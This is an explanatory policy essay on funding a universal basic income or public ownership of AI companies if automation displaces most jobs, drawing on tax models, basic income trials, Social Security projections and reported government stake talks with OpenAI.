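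A means-tested benefit could leave all three people in the earlier example with the same incomes as they would have under the UBI. It would pay the cleaner $10,000 and the electrician nothing, and the lawyer would owe $10,000 in tax. The government's budgeted spending would be $10,000 instead of $36,000. In practice, the two differ mainly in administration. A UBI keeps arriving when someone loses a job, while a means-tested benefit usually requires an application and proof of income, and some people who qualify never apply.

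Estimates of net cost can make a UBI look cheap. In 2017 the philosopher Karl Widerquist estimated the cost of paying $12,000 to each American adult and $6,000 to each child. He put the gross cost at $3.4 trillion a year and the net cost at $539 billion, less than a sixth as much. To get the lower figure, he assumed that people who gained from the scheme would pay 50 percent tax on what they earned, so a waiter who earned an extra $100 would keep $50.

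The tax rate on each extra dollar is therefore a better guide to the economic burden than either total, because it affects how much people work. US governments at all levels collect about 25 percent of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate that raising that much would take a flat tax of about 31 percent on personal income or 37.5 percent on consumption. By the same method, adding the full cost of the UBI raises the income tax rate to 47 percent, or the consumption tax rate to 56 percent. A country could function with such rates, and several in Europe come close, but "impossible" was a fair description of the politics in the United States in 2022.

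### The same sum in 2050

On Roubini's growth path, the economy quadruples to about $132 trillion by 2050 in today's prices. (The $95 trillion given earlier is in 2017 prices.) The table shows what different payments would cost as a share of GDP, assuming a 2050 population of 360 million, including 285 million adults.

| Payment in 2050, in today's prices | Roubini's path | Steady 3.5 percent growth | Steady 2.5 percent growth |
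|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 for everyone | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| $60,000 for every adult | 13% | 23% | 29% |
| $12,000 for everyone, raised in line with average income | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Four fifths of all wages, raised in line with average income | 44% | 44% | 44% |

If the payment stays at $12,000, growth makes it cheap. But output per person would rise from about $97,000 to $367,000, so the payment would be as small a share of it as $3,200 a year is today. That might matter little for food or clothes if robots made them cheaply, but it would matter a lot for rent in any city where richer people also wanted to live.

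The second row is much more favorable to Roubini's case. Typical full-time workers now earn a little over $60,000 a year. If the economy grows as he predicts, the government could pay that much to every adult in 2050 for about the same share of GDP as $1,000 a month would take today. People who lost their jobs could keep roughly their present standard of living, and those who still had jobs would get the money too.

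They would still fall far behind the owners of the machines. If wages kept pace with the economy, a job that pays $60,000 now would pay almost $230,000 in 2050. The last row shows the cost of compensating people at that level. The payments would go only to those who lost their jobs, so this is not a UBI, and the estimate assumes that labor would otherwise still earn 55 percent of income. Economic growth would not make these payments more affordable, because they would grow just as fast.

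Even the flat $60,000 would be hard to afford much before 2050. In 2040 it would still take more than a quarter of GDP.

### Most revenue comes from work

Governments now collect most of their revenue from the kind of income Roubini expects to disappear. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in 85 percent of U.S. federal revenue between October 2025 and April 2026. Withheld taxes, which employers mostly take out of paychecks, made up two thirds of revenue. The corporate income tax brought in 6 percent, about as much as customs duties.

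If a government taxes labor income at the rate t and capital income at the lower rate k, its revenue as a share of all income is

revenue / income = t × s + k × (1 − s)

where s is the labor share. Take a country with an income of $100 billion, where workers earn 60 percent and pay 30 percent tax, while owners of capital pay 15 percent. The government collects $18 billion from workers and $6 billion from owners, or 24 percent of income in total. Automation then raises income to $400 billion and cuts the labor share to 10 percent. The government now collects $12 billion from workers and $54 billion from owners. Its revenue has almost tripled, but it has fallen to 16.5 percent of income.

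Whether this government is better off depends on what it has promised. It has billions to spare if it keeps pensions, schools and hospitals at their old standard. But if voters expect these to improve as fast as the economy grows, it has to find another 7.5 percent of income before it pays for a UBI.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, find the same split in a model of the 27 European Union countries. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 percent of tasks in private companies and 2.5 percent in public services, and output rises by 12 percent. Budget deficits grow by nearly 1 percent of GDP if public services expand to meet rising demand, but shrink by 1.5 percent of GDP if governments keep services at their old level. Services could expand by at most 7.3 percent without increasing deficits, less than the 11.3 percent people would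 want.

Cash benefits work similarly. Bastani and colleagues normally let them grow with the economy, but they also test benefits that rise only with prices or wages. Those benefits shrink as a share of the economy, which more than offsets the growth in deficits. However, the model assumes that everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work, so it leaves out the cost of supporting people without jobs, which would be the largest cost in Roubini's forecast.

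Higher taxes on the remaining workers could not fill the gap. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a tax on labor can raise:

maximum revenue / output = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is again the labor share, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax takes more of their pay. With ε at 0.5 and a labor share of 55 percent, the maximum revenue is 43 percent of output. With a labor share of 10 percent, the maximum is 9.5 percent of output, about half of what the federal government collects now, and the government would have to take 95 percent of every paycheck to get it.

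### What would happen to Social Security?

Roubini made his prediction in answer to a question about Social Security, which is funded mainly by a tax on wages. In 2025 about 185 million workers paid in and 70 million people received benefits, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). The program took in $1,449 billion, paid out $1,609 billion, and covered the difference from its reserves.

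The reserves for retirement benefits will run out in the fourth quarter of 2032. The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026) reports that benefits would then fall by 22 percent unless Congress acts. Congress could delay this cut by letting the retirement program draw on the separate fund for disabled workers. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026) notes that the two funds together would last until the third quarter of 2034. After that, the program could pay 83 percent of the benefits it has promised, and by 2100 only 65 percent.

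Over the next 75 years, the shortfall averages 4.42 percent of the wages the program taxes, or about 1.5 percent of GDP. A UBI of $1,000 a month would cost eight times as much. So as long as most people have jobs, the country can repair its pensions far more cheaply with somewhat higher taxes, lower benefits or later retirement.

Roubini is right that this would change if the jobs disappeared. Social Security's income this year, excluding interest, equals 12.91 percent of taxable wages, and its costs equal 15.37 percent. If four fifths of those wages disappeared and nothing replaced the lost taxes, the program could pay only about a sixth of its benefits. Rapid growth would not help unless it raised wages, because the program does not tax profits. Many younger people would also not qualify for a pension, which generally requires ten years of taxed earnings.

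A UBI could replace part of the Social Security pension. The average pension is about $23,000 a year, so a UBI of $12,000 would cover roughly half of it. If the government reduced each pension by the amount of the UBI, it would save up to about $800 billion a year. If it abolished Social Security to help pay for the UBI, the average pensioner would lose about $11,000 a year.

### What else could governments tax?

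As long as people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting toward taxes on consumption, which still reach wealth when wages shrink. A steady 25 percent tax on spending has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. For example, a retired owner of $100,000 in shares can sell them, buy $80,000 worth of goods and pay the other $20,000 in tax.

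A consumption tax also gives people no reason to spend sooner, because they pay the same rate whenever they spend. An annual tax on investment returns encourages earlier spending by making saving less rewarding. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can replace such a tax with a consumption tax and leave everyone at least as well off. If the government pays the money out equally, a consumption tax can leave poor families better off, despite its reputation for hurting them because they spend most of their income. At a 25 percent rate, a family that spends $30,000 pays $7,500 and can receive far more than that back.

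The United States is the only rich country without a national value-added tax, the usual way to tax consumption, so it would have to build most of the system from scratch. High rates would also encourage people to buy things off the books, or to do chores themselves instead of paying for a machine or a service. Consumption is now about two thirds of the economy, but it may be a smaller share in 2050. If 10 percent growth requires investing 45 percent of output, consumption cannot be more than 55 percent. A UBI that cost 13 percent of GDP would then require a tax of at least 24 percent on all consumption, on top of whatever the government already needed.

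Roubini wants to tax the winners, which could mean taxing profits more heavily. The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff argues in *Will AI pay off the West's debts?* that capital is harder to tax than labor because its owners are fewer and politically more powerful, and because they can move it abroad. He therefore warns governments not to assume that growth from AI will raise revenue by as much as past growth did. For example, a programmer in Ohio can't easily move her job to Ireland to save tax, but her employer may be able to register its patents and report its profits there.

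Data centers and robot factories are harder to move once companies have built them, because they need land, power lines and water, and their customers stay where they are. Another advantage of taxing consumption is that the tax is due where the buyer lives, even if the seller is based in another country.

Korinek and Lockwood also separate the normal return on capital from what economists call rents, which are profits beyond what an investor needs to go ahead. Suppose investors will build a data center for a return of 6 percent a year. If they expect exactly 6 percent, a tax may stop them from building it. If they expect 30 percent because they have few competitors, the government could take much of the other 24 percentage points and they would still build. A few dominant AI companies might earn very large rents, and so might the owners of scarce land, rare minerals or unique data. But rents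 are hard to tell from luck. A company that earns 30 percent may be the one survivor of ten risky ventures, and investors might not have funded any of the ten if they had expected most of the winner's profit to be taxed away.

Taxes on AI can fall on either capital or consumption. An annual tax on computer chips or robots is a tax on capital, so it discourages companies from buying them. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, can be a consumption tax if only households pay it. A parent who subscribes to an AI tutor would pay the tax, but a hospital that uses the same model to plan shifts would not. Korinek and Lockwood favor the second kind as long as people remain the main consumers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wanted to tax automation for a different purpose, to stop companies from automating too much. The two positions are compatible, but a tax that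 slows automation will also raise less money for a UBI.

In Korinek and Lockwood's most extreme scenario, AI systems own the capital and reinvest what they earn, so the government can't raise much by taxing wages or human spending. Taxing the capital itself more heavily provides more for people alive now but slows its growth, which leaves less for future generations. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent. The best rate is about 11 percent if capital could grow by 20 percent a year and the model uses another common assumption about how willing people are to wait. Roubini expects the winners to be people who own the machines, so his forecast doesn't need such a tax. A government that owned shares in AI companies could also collect some of the money as dividends.

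Governments could therefore pay for a substantial UBI in 2050 if growth comes anywhere near what Roubini predicts, but they would need new taxes to do it. Those would take years to set up, and the best time to start would be while most people still have jobs and the current taxes still raise enough money.

### What trials have found about work

Another common objection is that people would stop working if the state paid them whether or not they worked. Researchers have tested this by giving money to randomly chosen people and comparing them with others who got little or none.

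OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran a trial in Texas and Illinois from late 2020 to late 2023. It paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000 similar people. The larger payments raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 percent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reported that recipients of the $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be working or looking for work. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. Recipients spent more time on leisure and did not end up in better jobs.

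So people worked roughly 4 or 5 percent less, which is far from a mass exit from work. Labor earns about 55 percent of income, so if every American cut back that much, the economy would shrink by a little over 2 percent.

The Finnish government's trial found no such decline. In 2017 and 2018 it paid 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 a basic income of €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. The comparison group stayed on ordinary unemployment benefits, which were about the same size but shrank when people earned money. Recipients therefore gained much more from taking a job, yet in the first year they worked no more than the comparison group. In the second measurement year they worked 78 days on average, about six days more than the comparison group. But by then the government had tightened the rules for people on ordinary benefits, so the basic income may not explain the difference.

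The Finnish result is discouraging for people who expect a UBI to get the unemployed back to work. It is also somewhat reassuring for those who fear that a UBI would make people stop working, because recipients no longer had to look for jobs and still found as many. The trial provides little evidence about how people react to extra income, since most recipients had about as much money as before unless they found work.

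A German charity, Mein Grundeinkommen, tested a larger payment with the research institute DIW Berlin. From 2021 to 2024, 122 people received €1,200 a month, and researchers compared them with nearly 1,600 others. All of them were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had middling incomes at the start. Recipients went on working about 40 hours a week on average, as did the comparison group. They saved much of the money and reported being more satisfied with their lives. With so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a fall in hours as small as the American one. Because the recipients lived alone, they also had no partner's wage to fall back on if they worked less.

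The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in rural Kenya. It pays every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for 12 years. In other villages it paid the same amount for two years or gave about $500 at once, and 100 villages received nothing. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that after about two years, people in villages that received money worked as much in total as people in villages that didn't. Many had moved from working for wages to running small businesses, such as shops. For someone who can't afford stock or a sewing machine, cash can make work more rewarding. Few Americans are in that position, and there would be fewer if robots could run small businesses.

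### What trials can't show about a world without jobs

All of these trials measured whether people with a basic income choose to work. That choice matters much less if machines have taken most of the jobs. Suppose 60 people want work and there are jobs for 12. If 20 of them stop looking because of a UBI, the 12 jobs still get done, and the other 40 people have less competition. Korinek and Lockwood similarly argue that taxes do less harm by discouraging work once work produces little of the economy's income.

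The risk is greater during the transition. If the tasks that still need people hold back the rest of the economy, as in the example of the builder, even a small fall in hours could reduce output significantly. A large UBI in the early 2030s, during the hiring boom that Roubini expects, would draw people away from work while employers still needed them.

The trials also left out much of what a national UBI would change. Recipients got the money without paying the taxes that would fund it, and a worker who loses 47 cents of each extra dollar may cut back more than one who only receives a check. Most knew the payments would stop after two or three years, so quitting a good job would have been rash. Except in Kenya, where whole villages received the money, recipients lived mostly among people who got no payments and still went to work. A lifelong payment to a whole country could change what people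 think of someone who doesn't work, and a trial of a few thousand people can't measure that.

### Would people miss the work?

Roubini worried in 2022 that people living on a basic income would feel like parasites. The trials give only modest support to this fear. Finnish recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 in the comparison group, although fewer than a third of them answered the survey. The German recipients were also more satisfied. In the American trial, stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement faded by the second. So taking the money did not seem to humiliate people, but most of the Germans and many of the Americans had jobs and could think of the payment as a bonus.

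In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, the economist Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated the value of work from the value of money in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some refugees paid work, gave others a similar amount of cash without work, and compared both with a third group. The work improved mental well-being much more than the cash did, and two thirds of those given work were willing to continue for a while without pay. Refugee camps are very different from American suburbs, and boredom there must be extreme. Still, the experiment is closer to Roubini's scenario than any basic income trial, because the refugees had almost no chance of finding other work.

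In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the whole community had lost its work when the textile factory closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books, even though the library had stopped charging a fee. Men walked more slowly and lost track of their days. But the villagers were very poor, and their unemployment benefits were small and temporary, so the study can't show how they would have lived on a secure income.

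Korinek and Lockwood discuss whether such reasons justify making payments conditional on work. They cite a finding by Korinek and Megan Juelfs that a work requirement makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to take a job. For example, a man may underestimate how much he needs a reason to get up in the morning, or his job may help keep his neighborhood peaceful. Otherwise, people do better if they get the money either way and choose for themselves whether to work.

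Much of the harm may come from falling short of what other people expect. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they reached retirement age, although their daily lives hardly changed. They still had no job, but people no longer expected them to have one. If the same is true under a UBI, Roubini's objection would be most serious in the 2030s, when people without jobs would still have neighbors with jobs, and would weaken as not working became normal.

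## What could share out the income from AI besides a basic income?

Roubini's alternative to a UBI is for the public to own part of the companies whose machines do the work. He calls this socialism, and in July he said AI companies were already willing to hand over stakes. So far only OpenAI has shown much interest. At its latest valuation, the stake it discussed would earn about $7 a year for each American.

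### OpenAI's 5 percent

By June 2026, White House officials had been discussing a public stake with OpenAI's Sam Altman for over a year, according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", which would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households. American Action Forum, a think tank, mentions reports that OpenAI might donate shares to start the fund.

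In early June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half of the leading AI companies. President Trump preferred a small stake. He told reporters it would be "a beautiful thing" and would make Americans rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

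A week later, Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies", according to Smillie (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that the White House had released no details by the end of July. Neither side has announced an agreement since.

OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give up similar stakes, which would keep its shareholders from being the only ones to lose out. But Google, Meta and Anthropic gave no sign that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump had named Anthropic as a candidate in June, yet Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described the company as not taking part. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. Anthropic has backed a related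 idea in a policy paper, "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

Altman, who helped to fund the American trial of $1,000 a month, now argues that a financial stake is the best way to share the gains, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). This is less of a change than the headlines suggest, because his 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, had already proposed that large companies give a public fund 2.5 percent of their value every year, in shares. He estimated that the fund, together with a tax on land, could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. In 2024 he suggested giving people a share of computing power instead, which they could use or sell. The contribution now proposed is smaller than in 2021, because a handful of AI companies would give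 5 percent once, an amount the earlier plan would have collected from every large company in two years.

Skeptics think OpenAI has other motives. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favor. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The motive matters less than the terms. A self-interested gift can still be worth having, but it would be a bad deal if the government weakened its rules in return.

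### How large would a public holding have to be?

In November OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A 5 percent stake at that valuation would be worth $62.5 billion. The table shows what this and larger stakes would be worth to each of 341.8 million Americans if the stakes returned 4 percent a year.

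| Public holding | Total value | Value per American | Yearly income per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $183 | $7 |
| All of OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $3,660 | $146 |
| Sanders's proposed fund | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |
| A fund that pays $1,000 a month | $103 trillion | $300,000 | $12,000 |

OpenAI loses money, so for now the government could pay even the $7 only by selling shares. The government's percentage stake would also shrink whenever OpenAI issued new shares to raise money, unless the government bought some of them.

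Sanders's office promised a dividend of $1,000 a year, which his fund could pay if it returned a little under 5 percent. That dividend is a twelfth of the UBI Roubini had in mind in 2022. A fund big enough to pay the whole UBI would be worth considerably more than all the companies on the American stock market combined, which are worth roughly $70 trillion.

The sums would be very different in Roubini's 2050. If the economy reached $132 trillion in today's prices, and owners of capital received 90 percent of income and reinvested half of it, they would have about $59 trillion left to pay out. A public holding of 7 percent of all the country's capital could pay everyone $12,000 a year, and 29 percent could pay every adult $60,000. But the public would need a share of everything that earns a profit, including robot factories, power stations and land. A stake in OpenAI would help only to the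 extent that the money went to OpenAI rather than to its suppliers, customers or rivals. Someone who bought the leading internet companies in 1999, for example, would have owned plenty of AOL and Yahoo, a little of Amazon and none of Google, which was not yet on the stock market.

The government already has something similar to a stake in every American company, because the federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of profits. If OpenAI made a profit of $100 billion and paid out everything left after tax, the government would receive $21 billion in tax and just under $4 billion from a 5 percent stake. Raising the tax rate by 4 points would bring in about the same amount and would also apply to companies that don't exist yet. But a stake can gain value long before there are profits to tax, and it is harder for a company to avoid by reporting its profits abroad.

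### Alaska and Norway

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* reports that Altman modeled his plan on the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaskans created the fund by constitutional amendment in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, mostly between $1,000 and $2,000 in the past decade. The dividend is the closest thing the United States has to a UBI, and people expect it to continue, unlike the payments in most trials. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it had no effect on how many Alaskans had jobs, though more worked part-time.

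Alaska's fund is worth more than $100,000 per resident, enough to pay each of them several thousand dollars a year. It pays less because the state also uses the earnings to run schools and other services while charging no income tax. Politicians decide each year how much residents receive in cash. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap.

Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion, or over $350,000 per Norwegian. It pays no dividends, but the government may spend around 3 percent of it a year on public services. If the government sent out that 3 percent in cash instead, each person would get nearly $11,000 a year. So a country can build a fund large enough for something close to a UBI, but Norway needed three decades of oil money and had only about 5 million people to share it.

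Sanders cites both funds as precedents. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that technology companies are very different from the industries behind such funds. One difference is that the oil under Norwegian waters belonged to the state from the start, whereas OpenAI's shares belong to its investors, employees and founding nonprofit. Another is that Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent and invests the proceeds in thousands of foreign companies, so its savings would survive if oil became worthless. A fund of AI shares would instead tie the public's income to one industry. The Congressional Research Service warns that booms in canals, railways and the internet all ended in sharp falls. If the same happened to AI, the dividend would shrink just as laid-off workers needed it.

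### Giving people capital of their own

The public can also own capital without the state holding it. Korinek mentions "universal basic capital" as an alternative to UBI in The Singju Post's *The $100 Trillion Question*, a transcript of an interview at Harvard, but he leaves the design open. The term generally means giving each person shares or other assets and letting them live partly on the returns. It is hard to decide whether people should be allowed to sell them. Someone who sells at 22 to pay off a car loan may have nothing left at 40, but assets that can't be sold are closer to a pension, and somebody else has to manage them.

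A universal inheritance, which Roubini mentioned in November, is a lump sum that people can usually spend as they like. The French economist Thomas Piketty has proposed giving everyone €120,000 at the age of 25. About 4.4 million Americans turn 25 each year, so paying each of them $100,000 would cost $440 billion, or 1.3 percent of GDP. That is affordable, and recipients could use the money to train or start a business. But $100,000 earns only $4,000 a year at 4 percent, far less than a wage, and a 45-year-old who lost her job the year after the plan began would get nothing.

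Trump Accounts already exist, on a much smaller scale. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 through 2028, families can add up to $5,000 a year, and the money goes into funds that track the American stock market. If the funds earn 5 percent a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by the time the child turns 18. A family that adds the full $5,000 every year will have about $140,000 more. Accounts of this kind spread ownership mostly to children whose parents have money to save.

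According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, officials have discussed putting AI shares into these accounts. OpenAI's 5 percent would come to about $850 per child. Adults, the people Roubini expects to lose their jobs, would get nothing directly.

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, proposes a "universal basic share" in The Manila Times. Despite its name, it is a limit on how much of the world's wealth any person or small group may hold. He fears that a few thousand people who control AGI could end democracy, and that even today's millionaires could end up in the underclass. A basic income would do little to prevent that, since a government can pay everyone $12,000 and still answer to whoever owns the machines. But a limit on wealth doesn't by itself get money to anybody, and a billionaire could escape it by moving unless most countries enforced it.

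The designs differ most in who makes the decisions and who loses if the investments do badly:

| Design | Who owns the assets | Who controls them | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund of donated AI shares | The government | Undecided | The public, through smaller payments |
| Sanders's fund | The government | A seven-member commission | The public, after shareholders have given up half |
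| Alaska's fund | The state | A state corporation invests and politicians set the dividend | Residents, through dividends and services |
| Norway's fund | The state | The central bank invests and parliament sets the spending | Everyone, but spread over many years |
| Universal basic capital | Each person | Each person or a manager | Each person |
| Universal inheritance | Each person | Each person | Each person |
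| Trump Accounts | Each child | The family, within limits on investments | Each child |
| Basu's share | Private owners, up to a limit | Private owners | Private owners |

### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company also decides which of the company's models are safe to release. If delaying a release would cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $6 billion on a 5 percent stake and about $62 billion on a 50 percent stake. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) says that even a small stake gives the government a financial reason to help these companies grow. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have an incentive never to let them fail.

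Sanders's bill would give the government half the shares, voting rights and seats on company boards. The government could overrule managers who took reckless risks, which a fund with 5 percent and no vote could not do. But the same powers would let a president reward friends or pressure a company over what its chatbot says. Companies could also challenge the compulsory transfer in court, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that some of the fund's money would go to housing and other public needs, so politicians would have to choose between those needs and the dividend.

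Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes in companies overlook their "civic dividends". The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows that such investments can at least make money. The government bought 9.9 percent of Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026). By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400 percent, a gain of about $35 billion, or $100 per American. But the purpose was to support an American chipmaker, and no household received a check. A fund meant to provide incomes would need a law that set its payouts, and managers whom the president could not easily dismiss.

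### Policies that keep people in work

Both of Roubini's options assume that people have permanently lost their wages. Most workers who lose a job today find another, often at lower pay, so other policies suit them better.

Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when someone moves to a lower-paid job. If a bookkeeper goes from a job at $50,000 to one at $42,000, the insurance might pay her half of the $8,000 difference each year for two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied an American wage insurance program for older workers who had lost jobs to imports. According to a summary by Karger and colleagues, the program shortened unemployment by almost four months on average, raised total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself. People accepted new jobs sooner because the insurance made up part of any pay cut.

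This evidence comes from an economy with plenty of vacancies. But a permanent version could help in a future where jobs remain but wages collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model. A worker whose wage fell from $30 an hour to $11 would get another $9.50 an hour, for a total of $20.50. It wouldn't help someone no employer would hire at any wage.

Retraining is the obvious answer if AI takes over office work long before robots can do physical work. The best programs train people for jobs that particular employers are trying to fill. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of four such programs and found that they raised earnings by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. These four screened their applicants carefully, though, and other programs have done much worse. Retraining also depends on there being enough jobs. In Roubini's scenario for 2050, there is work for only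 12 of every 62 people in the labor force, so training the other 50 would only make them better qualified for the same 12 jobs.

A job guarantee avoids this problem because the government does the hiring. Besides a wage, it offers the routine and company that people miss without work, which a UBI can't provide. Austria has tested the idea in Marienthal, the village Jahoda studied. From 2020 the public employment service offered a job to everyone there who had been unemployed for a year or more. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more money, more structure in their days and more contact with other people.

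But the program was tiny. If 80 percent of the American labor force needed guaranteed jobs, the government would have to employ about 136 million people. Paying them $15 an hour full-time would cost $4.2 trillion a year, excluding supervisors, which is slightly more than a UBI of $1,000 a month would cost. The government would also have to find them useful work that machines did not do better. A guarantee makes more sense in a recession, or in a region that has lost its main employer, when parks, schools and care homes could use the help.

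Shorter hours could share out whatever work is left. In 2009 the German economy shrank by more than 5 percent, but unemployment barely rose, partly because the government topped up the pay of workers whose employers cut their hours instead of dismissing them. France's permanent cut in the standard week from 39 to 35 hours was less successful, and economists still dispute whether it created any jobs. Shorter hours work best when workers are interchangeable, since a hospital that halves its surgeons' hours can't give the other half to unemployed cashiers. They also work best when hourly pay rises with productivity. If output and pay per hour both double, people can work 20 hours for the income they used to earn in 40. Roubini expects most of the gains to go to owners instead, in which case a 20-hour week would mean half the pay.

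### Free public services

Governments can also provide services directly, such as the universal health care that Roubini mentioned in November. Roughly half of Americans get health insurance through an employer, so mass job loss would take away coverage as well as pay. An employer's plan for one person costs more than $9,000 a year, which would use up most of a $12,000 UBI. Free health care would also give more to people who need more, such as diabetics, while a UBI would pay everyone the same amount.

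In 2017, researchers at University College London proposed that Britain, which already had free health care and schools, also provide free local transport and internet access, as well as free housing and meals for those who need them. They put the extra cost at about 2.3 percent of GDP, far below the cost of most UBI plans, largely because many people would not use the housing or meals. People could use these services whether or not they had jobs, so the services would help in any of the futures considered here, and robots might make them cheaper to provide. But officials would decide which services to offer, and people who would rather have the money to spend on something else would not get it.

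### What do economists and the public prefer?

Karger and colleagues asked their survey respondents about six policies: retraining, modernized unemployment insurance, a UBI, a job guarantee, a tax on computing and a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The last would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure.

Economists clearly favored retraining most, with 71.8 percent in favor and 19.9 percent against. They expected only a modest effect from it. In the rapid scenario, they thought it would raise labor force participation by 1 percentage point in 2030, or about 2.8 million people, and annual growth by 0.2 points. They gave it a 10 percent chance of happening.

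The economists split almost evenly on a UBI, with 37.4 percent for it and 38.2 percent against. It was the only policy they expected to reduce participation substantially, by 2 percentage points. More of them opposed the tax on computing (45.9 percent) and the job guarantee (56.8 percent). Only 13.7 percent favored the guarantee.

The public disagreed most sharply with economists about the job guarantee. Karger and colleagues found that 57.1 percent of the public supported it, while 47.9 percent supported a UBI. Voters facing mass unemployment might therefore demand government jobs before a basic income, whatever economists thought of the idea.

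These answers are weak evidence of which policy economists would choose in Roubini's 2050, because even in the rapid scenario they expected most people who wanted a job to have one. In such an economy, discouraging work is harmful and retraining can lead to jobs. Korinek, for example, says the country doesn't want a UBI now, because it would be hugely expensive and would discourage work that the economy relies on, but will need a UBI or universal basic capital if AGI arrives.

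### Are UBI and socialism the only choices?

Roubini's two options can be combined, because one describes how people receive money and the other describes where it comes from. Alaska does this by paying everyone an equal amount from a state-owned fund. The voters who defend this arrangement are mostly Republicans, who would not call it socialism. Wider ownership can also be private, as when an 18-year-old owns an index fund.

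The number of alternatives to a UBI depends on how much work remains. If most people keep jobs but earn less, governments can top up wages, retrain people, shorten the working week and provide more services, and they may never need a UBI. If 80 percent of the labor force has no job, most of those policies fail. People would then have to live on tax-funded payments, income from property or free services, all of which would require the owners of the machines to give something up. In that case, Roubini would be close to right about the choices available.

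Governments can act before they know how many workers AI will displace. Wage insurance and health coverage that doesn't depend on an employer would be useful even if the number were small. A public fund would need an early start because it takes decades to grow. If the United States put 1 percent of its present GDP, about $330 billion, into a broad mix of shares every year from 2027 and earned 5 percent a year after inflation, the fund would hold about $14 trillion by the end of 2050. At a 4 percent payout, that would give each American about $1,500 a year, roughly what Alaskans get now.
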